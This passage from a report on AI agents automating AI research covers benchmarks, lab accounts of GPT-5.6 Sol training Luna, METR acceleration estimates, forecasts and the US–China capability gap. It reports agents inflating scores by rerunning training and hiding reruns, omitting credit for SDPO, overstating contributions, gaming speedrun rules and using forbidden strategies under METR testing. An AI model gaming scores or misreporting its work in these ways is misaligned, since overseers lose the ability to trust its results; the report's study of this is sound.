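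Carefulness is harder to classify. The advice to check a baseline first fits in a sentence and surely appears many times in the models' training data, yet they don't always follow it. Faraday seems to have learned something in training that Codex did not get from written instructions, which resembles how people acquire tacit skill. But the two agents use different models, and someone might still write better instructions. The problem may also fade as models improve. RECLAIM's two stronger agents left their own versions unchecked in 20 runs, while the two weaker ones did so in 43.

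These tests don't cleanly measure what an agent can learn from a paper alone, because it may have learned about the paper in training. All four of RECLAIM's models are newer than the papers, so they may have learned from some of the authors' released code. In Replica, every agent scored lower on more recent papers. Falck's team suspects that this is partly because models have less text about those papers to learn from, although newer experiments also tend to need more computing. An agent's success with a famous paper may depend heavily on other people's explanations of it.

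These benchmarks are also weak evidence of what companies keep from each other. Most of the papers come from researchers who had no obvious reason to withhold a learning rate. RECLAIM's largest budget was 96 H100-hours, and none of the agents had to sustain a training run like Meta's OPT-175B, which lasted two months.

For smaller experiments, agents make it practical to give the authors' answers to only a random half of the attempts, a test that Raff's emails couldn't provide. A run in RECLAIM cost about $12, so the authors' time would probably be the most expensive part of the test.

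## AI agents asked to find a method with and without the paper

An agent that reproduces a published paper already knows the idea and knows that it works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes InnovationEval, a test in which agents have to find the idea as well. They try to invent a training method that improves a language model as much as one from a recent human paper. Two of the agents had never seen the paper. Two newer ones had probably read it in training, and Epoch also tried giving one agent the full text.

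### The method in the paper

The paper, from January 2026, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model learns from its own mistakes. In GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, every token of a wrong answer gets the same penalty, even if a single token caused the error. SDPO tries to work out which tokens were to blame:

1. The model answers a question, for example by writing a program.
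2. The training software checks the answer and collects feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. If the check returns only "right" or "wrong", a correct answer from another of the model's attempts can serve instead.
3. The software gives the same model the question again, now with the feedback, and calculates how probable the model finds each token of its original answer. The model doesn't write a new one.
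4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

The adjustment to a token depends on

log( probability with feedback / probability without feedback )

Suppose the program starts counting at 1 when it should start at 0. The model gave the token "1" a probability of 60%, but after reading the error message it gives it only 6%. The logarithm of 0.06 / 0.60 is about −2.3, so training strongly lowers the probability of that token. Most of the other tokens are about as probable as before, so their values are near zero and training barely changes their probabilities. The full method also compares the tokens the model could have written instead, so the model learns that "0" would have been better.

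SDPO is distillation with the model as its own teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is that it has seen the feedback. With SDPO, a model can learn even from a question it gets wrong every time, as long as the error messages are informative, whereas with GRPO it learns nothing from such a question. Other researchers have since found that SDPO improves a model quickly at first but that long training runs often collapse.

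### What the agents found without it

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, about thirty times the largest budget in RECLAIM. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and a sandbox kept the agents off the internet. Epoch asked them to develop a new post-training technique that scored better than a strong existing baseline. They had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

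Owen and Bye measured success as the share of SDPO's improvement that an agent achieved:

(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 60 and SDPO 70, for example, a method that scored 63.5 would get 35%. Sol got 35% on a generous reading. But its method also made training much slower, so the baseline could have been trained for longer in the same time. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out gains unrelated to the method, Sol's result fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from older techniques that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

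### How reruns inflated the results

Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Training is partly random, so the best of several runs usually beats the average even if nothing has changed. If runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of two averages about 0.6 points above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5 points. An agent that compares its best of ten with a single run of the baseline will probably find an improvement that doesn't exist.

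Picking the better runs can be legitimate. Andrychowicz and colleagues judged each PPO setting by its better runs, applying the same rule to every setting and saying so. InnovationEval's agents did neither. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the scores. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

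Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means getting a higher score without doing the task properly. The transcripts show that both agents recognised the reruns would falsely raise their scores, but Owen and Bye still can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A laboratory that used these agents would need someone to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

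### What changed when agents knew the answer

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models while Epoch was finishing the study. The models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised details of it. Epoch ran them on the same task, then ran Fable 5 again with the paper's text.

| Access to the paper | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% of SDPO's gain |
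| None | Claude Fable 5 | No improvement |
| Probably memorised | GPT-6 Astra | Highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Probably memorised | Claude Fable 5.1 | Tried SDPO and abandoned it |
| Full text | Claude Fable 5 | Still below SDPO's score |

Astra built its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name while working. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, but that change added little to its score.

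Owen and Bye conclude that agents still have trouble both having ideas and carrying them out. The best evidence for this is the run with the full text, because it used the same model that had failed without the paper. Comparing Sol with Astra is less informative, because Astra is newer and might have done better even if it had never read about SDPO. The results are also harder to interpret because Epoch had asked for a novel technique, which gave an agent that remembered SDPO some reason not to copy it faithfully.

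People also tend to fall short at first. Yu's team did with DeepSeek's published algorithm, but they treated the shortfall as a problem to solve. Fable 5.1 dropped a method because of early failures, even though it had good reason to believe in it. When a method is known to collapse in training, a few bad runs are weak evidence against it.

SDPO is also a demanding target. Many groups work on post-training, most of their ideas presumably fail, and Epoch chose one that had succeeded. The 15% therefore compares an agent with a successful paper rather than with an ordinary researcher, and a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no hint might well have found nothing as good. The experiment also covers only one method. If Epoch had picked a paper whose idea was easier to guess but harder to program, the gap between the conditions could have been quite different.

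A broader test supports the same conclusion, though in less detail. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports on a benchmark of 25 machine learning research problems from November 2026. Agents had 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

### A contest with a quick, exact score

Fable 5 did far better in an experiment that the AI company Prime Intellect published in August 2026. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by agents based on 18 models in a public contest to improve an optimizer, the procedure that uses a model's errors to adjust its weights. Contestants train a language model with only 124 million weights until its loss on new text falls to 3.28, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins. The contest is related to the speedrun in which other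 agents had tried to match records with the help of hints.

Prime Intellect's agents got no hints and no internet access. They started with a training script that needed 3,290 steps, and they knew that a better method existed. The best human entry, which the contest's organisers had not yet accepted, claimed 2,600. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Steps after one day | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed | Days |
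|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 saved 564 of the 690 steps between the baseline and the human record. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after a day, so these are each model's best runs, not typical ones. The long runs also had more time to improve, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 stayed ahead when Prime Intellect gave every model the same time, number of experiments or amount of text.

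Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap on the speedrun but made no progress in InnovationEval. Extra computing can't explain the difference, because its best speedrun had at most about 1,700 GPU-hours (eight chips for 8.7 days), well under the 3,000 Epoch gave it for InnovationEval.

The score probably explains more. The speedrun's model is small enough for an agent to test many ideas in a day, and the result is a single number that is hard to dispute. To claim a record, the agent must train its recipe eight times with random seeds it can't change. A checking program it can't edit accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe that isn't good enough would pass by luck about one time in a thousand. An agent gains almost nothing by repeating a run and keeping the best result, because the average includes the bad runs. Prime Intellect added these rules after agents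 in earlier experiments exploited the statistical test.

Prime Intellect had given the agents an estimate of the random variation between training runs, and it was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself by repeating training runs. In 42, it also discovered, without being told, that the same recipe gives slightly different results even with the same seed, because the chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. That variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows this can compare two recipes on one seed and detect a small difference with little compute.

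Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had similar ideas, and that the better ones ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or took a bug in their code as proof that the idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique that way. Stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds. They also retested ideas that had failed, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tried, and Fable 5 saved 31 steps with a late retest. Kimi K3 removed two parts of its recipe that had once produced a record, because a later change had made them useless.

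Another reason for the difference may be that Fable 5 already knew the speedrun's tricks, while SDPO was new to it. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes all resembled published ones, which the models had presumably been trained on, so the agents could draw on the literature without internet access. They had to find out which known tricks worked together, and with which settings. Much of the know-how in the PPO story was of this kind, and experiments are a good way to acquire it.

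Prime Intellect isn't sure that a trick from such a small contest would help train a large model. But a similar contest gave a similar result. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes agents without internet access that tried to speed up training an image classifier. The post reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record of 1.98 seconds, but Fable 5 could. Fable 5 also found ways to satisfy the rules without respecting their purpose.

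### Two research questions without a score

Much research has no such number to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Those researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

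The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus GPU credits. They could use the web, but the answers weren't online yet. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human team without seeing the team's work.

The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a directory was missing, an agent found the fault and fixed it. People had to repair one bug in the agents' software, and later asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

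Both papers failed anyway. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1, and both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. They said the experiments were badly motivated and the writing was hard to follow. Both papers would also have exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. The reviewers liked the literature reviews and were interested in minor findings from each agent.

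Both reviewers noted that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early ones, so the ideas were not the main problem. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and gave up on them when the tests failed. Because each agent started with its most ambitious idea, it ended up with one of its weakest. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the human paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

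The experiment covered only two papers and five runs, including pilots and a repeat, so the exact scores are weak evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers chose Opus 4.8 because it did best in trial runs with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of software doesn't seem to be the main cause.

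### Which failures show missing judgment?

Kirgis's team sorted the failures into five kinds. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable, responded unimaginatively when their research design was weak, failed to abandon approaches that weren't working, mismanaged their time and money, and drifted from their instructions.

Going over the page limit has little to do with research judgment, since a short program could have counted the pages. It is less clear whether the agents' use of time reflects their judgment. The persona agent planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours. It got encouraging results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It spent only a little over a third of its $3,000, and the other agent about 40%. An agent may underspend because it has a poor sense of how long six days is, as many of RECLAIM's agents seemed to. But a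 researcher who could see a promising experiment would have had a reason to spend the money. Given an extra day, the persona agent spent nine hours testing one new method, which failed, and then stopped.

The agents' response to criticism is better evidence that they lacked judgment. They could ask a second copy of the model to review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human experts, including the hand-picked data. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have collected better data or started again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools. The agents had the relevant information in writing but couldn't tell which parts mattered, much as one of the TEA laser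 laboratories had trouble with its electrodes.

In all three studies, agents misjudged failed experiments, blaming the idea when the problem was the test. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO too soon, Prime Intellect's weaker agents dropped useful changes after one run, and Opus 4.8 dropped its best hypotheses because of results on toy data. In the speedrun, another trial is easy to run and the score is reliable, so a good agent can recover from a wrong decision. With an open research question, it may take a day or more to discover the mistake, and there is no score that would reveal it.

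This judgment may not be tacit, since a rule like "Don't reject a hypothesis on toy data" is easy to write down. But Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents written instructions on how long to explore, and these made little difference. They suggest that developers could train agents with AI reviews as the reward, if the reviews are accurate. Their experiment can't show whether they are, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The team also disagrees about what went wrong. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they had committed to an approach and couldn't use feedback.

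The agents behaved more honestly here than in InnovationEval, perhaps because InnovationEval's agents had a score to raise. Kirgis's team read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive early claims when the evidence went against them. One agent checked a surprising result that would have reversed its conclusion and found an error in the statistics. A quick score is useful for research, but it also gives agents something to game, which is why Prime Intellect needed its eight runs and locked checking program.

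How much the lack of judgment will slow AI research depends on how much of that research resembles the speedrun. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick progress on problems such as efficiency, where a result is easy to check, but not explosive progress overall. Both worked on the shadow evaluations, and they acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. Their argument is that the slowest part of the work limits the whole. If agents can speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is

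1 / ( (1 − *p*) + *p* / *s* )

If half the work goes a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, but if 95% of the work does, research goes about 17 times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended questions and how much is steady improvement of a known measure.

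## An AI model working inside its own lab: GPT-5.6 Sol's training of Luna

The agents that tried to rebuild or rediscover published methods worked as outsiders. An agent inside a leading laboratory can also read the company's code, settings and records of earlier runs. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had worked this way to post-train a smaller model called Luna.

### What Sol did

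OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the launch post of 9 July, presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as the mid-priced model and Luna as the cheapest, but doesn't describe how Sol trained Luna. OpenAI described the training in a presentation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. After Luna's pre-training, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, telling it to find the right training configuration, pick suitable GPUs, start the training script and check that everything was running properly. OpenAI showed the prompt with parts blacked out.

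Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said in the presentation that in the past a team of senior researchers might have done this job, and that "the automated researcher is pretty close". Mowshowitz, in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, quotes Tejal Patwardhan, also of OpenAI, as saying "GPT-5.6 sol post-trained luna!"

On 11 July their colleague Jason Liu gave a more modest account. Most of the configuration already existed because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the training. Liu estimated that the work would have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks, but he still called it a huge deal.

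Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suspected that Sol had done less than that. Jurkovic thought Sol had taken a configuration, made small changes to the file that schedules runs, and started a run in a controlled environment, separate from the training of the Luna that customers use. Jurkovic asked OpenAI to confirm this, and *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* reproduces the answer from OpenAI's Ted Sanders. Sanders said that Sol had come nowhere near rebuilding the company's infrastructure and data from scratch, but had done much more than press a play button. The task had previously needed skilled employees. Sanders didn't say whether the run had produced the released Luna. Mowshowitz's verdict was "impressive but overstated", which seems fair. None of these accounts includes a score for the resulting model or the number of attempts Sol needed.

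The launch post does include scores on some of OpenAI's own tests of AI research work, in percent:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 68.3 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Writing fast code for chips | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| Improving a small model's training recipe | 9.7 | 14.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Post-training another model | 50.3 | 51.5 | 29.6 | 38.8 |

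Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 at post-training another model, so the agent's skill matters. But Terra, OpenAI's mid-priced model, did as well as Sol, and better on the training recipe, so OpenAI might have got the same result with Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### The files Sol started from

Liu's correction shows that the recipe came from people at OpenAI, who had already worked out how to post-train a GPT-5.6 model and had saved the result as a configuration and a script. Those files included even the settings that a paper would have left out, so Sol could look them up. Yu's team had to run experiments to fill such gaps in DeepSeek's paper.

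Sol did much worse in InnovationEval, where it had no such help. But that task also required a new idea, which Luna's training didn't, so the contrast can't show how much the files contributed. OpenAI could find out by giving Sol the pre-trained Luna and the same GPUs but only public code, then comparing the two finished models.

The adaptation may still have required some skill, since Meta's settings from small trials hadn't always suited OPT-175B. But Sol was adapting settings in the opposite direction, from a larger model to a smaller one, where a failed run costs less. OpenAI hasn't said which settings Sol changed.

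The estimate of two weeks for two researchers should also be treated with caution. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November, four months later, when its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. It would be surprising if an agent that fails most tasks of that length could manage a two-week one. Perhaps the researchers would have spent much of the two weeks waiting for runs and following established steps, or perhaps OpenAI presented a success and did not report failures. In the November results, agents also succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which was part of Sol's job with Luna, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

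### Looking things up instead of rediscovering them

Agents can recover an unstated detail by experiment, wherever they work, as Prime Intellect's agents did when they found good settings for the speedrun. As agents improve, an outsider should need little more than computing power to find a missing number. The experiments take little computing power for a model as small as the speedrun's, but far more for one that trains on thousands of GPUs for weeks, and a company without those GPUs can't run them at all.

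An outsider can rediscover a withheld detail in the same way and with the same effort, but an agent inside the laboratory can look it up, along with records of what failed. Such records helped AiScientist even though they covered only its own attempts, and a large laboratory has years of them. A new employee might need months to read the relevant ones, while an agent can search them before starting a run.

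Heavy use of agents may also mean that less of a laboratory's know-how exists only in people's heads, because an agent's work leaves a trail of code, instructions and logs. A researcher who leaves would then take a smaller share of the know-how, but files are easier to steal than a person's judgment.

Companies already withhold details about automated research itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Its team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with access to data on unreleased models, computing and staff. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its conclusions, but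 rivals can't learn Anthropic's methods from them.

### What researchers still decide

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

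Only some items on this list are evidence that models lack judgment. A company would probably want people to decide whether to deploy a model even if an agent could decide well. OpenAI also has a safety reason to keep people involved. It acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round makes the next more capable (Fortune, 2026). Choosing which ideas to pursue is different, because OpenAI would gain a great deal by leaving that to its agents if they were good at it.

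Anthropic describes a larger role for its model. According to The Decoder, the company said in early June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions". Anthropic had not reached full recursive self-improvement, but said it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as a decision. If Claude chooses twenty small experiments and a person chooses the method for a training run that costs many millions of dollars, the person has made the most important decision but only about 5% of the total.

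METR's own tests suggest that the gap in judgment is real. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits what Kirgis's team found, though METR's staff may also have preferred their own approach.

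Reinforcement learning has helped less with choosing research directions than with coding, because it takes months to learn whether a direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree. But a laboratory has training data that outsiders lack. When a researcher rejects an agent's plan or picks one of five proposed experiments, the choice reflects some of that person's judgment, even if they couldn't explain it. A laboratory could record thousands of these choices and train a model on them, which would pass some of its researchers' tacit knowledge to the model.

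### Copying a skill instead of hiring for it

Once a model has a skill, its owner can copy it. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) calls such a skill tacit machine knowledge, because a model, like an experienced person, can do things that nobody can fully explain. (Chatterji is OpenAI's chief economist, but the company did not support the paper.) A company can duplicate a model's weights, rent the model out over the internet or train another model on its outputs without anyone having to explain the skill, which can therefore "remain tacit while moving at software speed".

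Each new weapons designer needed years of practice to build up the skill, but a second copy of a model is as good as the first as soon as it runs. A company without experienced researchers might then rent or download a model with their skills instead of paying the sums that Meta reportedly offered.

Chatterji and colleagues don't go that far. Their main example is Giuseppe, an AI system that the food company NotCo uses to imitate animal products with plants. One of its early milk recipes included dill, which turned the milk green. The system had detected useful properties in dill but missed the colour, which anyone in the kitchen would have noticed. NotCo's chefs and food scientists made and tasted the recipes and fed their judgments back, and Giuseppe eventually led them to a successful mixture that included pineapple and cabbage. NotCo now offers Giuseppe to other companies, including the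 chocolate maker Barry Callebaut, which contributes its own expertise. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that access to a model isn't enough, because the model doesn't come with the organisation's context or aims.

Collins had already joined an older version of this argument, about a home bread-making machine that the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka made famous. The machine's designers had learned from a baker how to twist the dough. In 2007 Ribeiro and Collins disputed the claim that the machine contained the baker's tacit knowledge. Chatterji and colleagues cite this criticism and reply that they need only the weaker claim that a product can preserve some knowledge and get other people's work started.

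To train Luna, Sol needed a configuration stored on OpenAI's computers, which customers who rent Sol don't get. OpenAI could have trained Sol on its internal recipes until the weights contained them, but it would have good reason not to, since customers could then ask Sol for them. Renting Sol therefore probably gives a company general skill at running experiments and fixing code, but not the withheld details that a recruit from OpenAI might know. Someone who stole both the weights and the internal files would have the skill and the details. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if an American company soon trained a model able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

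So far, models seem to be replacing junior hires. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that GPT-5.6 would be preferable to a human research intern for most tasks. Brown works for the company that sells the model, but The Information also expected OpenAI to offer few human internships. Udinmwen reports that coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day for OpenAI's heaviest users, which would be almost $6 million over 250 working days. A company that can't afford famous researchers may not be able to afford to use agents this heavily either.

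### METR's measurements and the shortened forecasts

METR concluded in early November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

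The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the benchmarks have clear answers. Mowshowitz finds the conclusion unsurprising, but concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The evidence for acceleration comes largely from Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

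In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

On 20 November METR followed with tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. When METR tested Sol before its release,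 Sol used forbidden strategies so often that METR could not establish a horizon for it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote a scenario called *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's work at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues, who belong to the group, converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without its automated ones. These are some of their methods:

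| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in models' research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All the authors now expect this in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts had been the earliest in the group, previously gave a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

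The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July. In November the group put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because the earlier figures covered many kinds of progress and the November one covered only the speed of research. But one assessment moved the forecasts a long way, and outsiders can't read most of the evidence behind it.

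### Compute and judgment as limits

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than it had seemed, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models must supply more research labour, that labour must produce more useful research, and that research must produce better models. The first step now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. The second depends on computing power, since both human and AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views of this limit, but a shortage could still come later.

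Some methods may also show their value only at large scale. If so, a thousand agents running small experiments can't find them, and progress would have to wait for bigger clusters. METR didn't find a bottleneck, which is some evidence against both worries, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

Kapoor and Narayanan use a formula that gives an estimate of how much the work left to people limits the speed-up. If progress is proportional to the work done, a 1.7-fold speed-up means that agents have taken over at least 41% of the work, even if they do their part instantly. A tenfold speed-up would require them to take over at least 90%, including much of what OpenAI says its people still do, such as judging which ideas and results to pursue.

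The forecasters and the sceptics disagree most about how good that judgment already is. In the typical case that fits METR's estimate, the AI Futures Project's full model assumes that AI had the research taste (skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results) of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by public models was useful. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, or the forecasters may be inferring taste from a speed-up that came mostly from faster coding and more experiments. If faster coding explains most of the speed-up, agents will have less left to speed up, and the February 2027 median is too early.

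## How many months rivals trail, and how they catch up

If AI speeds up research at the leading laboratories, how long they stay ahead will depend partly on how quickly rivals learn the same methods. The best-measured gap is between the leading American companies, which keep their models' weights private, and the Chinese companies behind them, most of which let anyone download theirs. Estimates of this gap from 2026 range from a few weeks to about eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from using different tests and different definitions of catching up.

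### How CAISI and Epoch AI measure the lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, uses a statistical method from school testing. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, CAISI (2026) gave each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all its results. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every extra 400 points multiplies its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

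CAISI converted the gap from points to months by finding the older American model closest to DeepSeek's level. That was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

The two sets of results come from different tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. A company can tune its model to a public test, or the answers can get into its training data by accident. Outsiders can't check a private test, though, and CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competing countries. In its favour, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly.

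In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. That is two months shorter than the lag in the DeepSeek evaluation, but the difference may partly reflect the choice of tests. A single test of abstract reasoning carried a fifth of the weight in the DeepSeek evaluation, and DeepSeek's model scored 46% on it against GPT-5.5's 79%. The July assessment lists no such test.

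Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the data and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

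That rule favors the followers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the previous November, but both scores are uncertain by several points, so the rule may treat them as equal. When the researchers required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. The estimated lag is therefore four, six or eight months, depending on how it is measured.

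In a separate comparison by country, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

### Why other estimates are shorter

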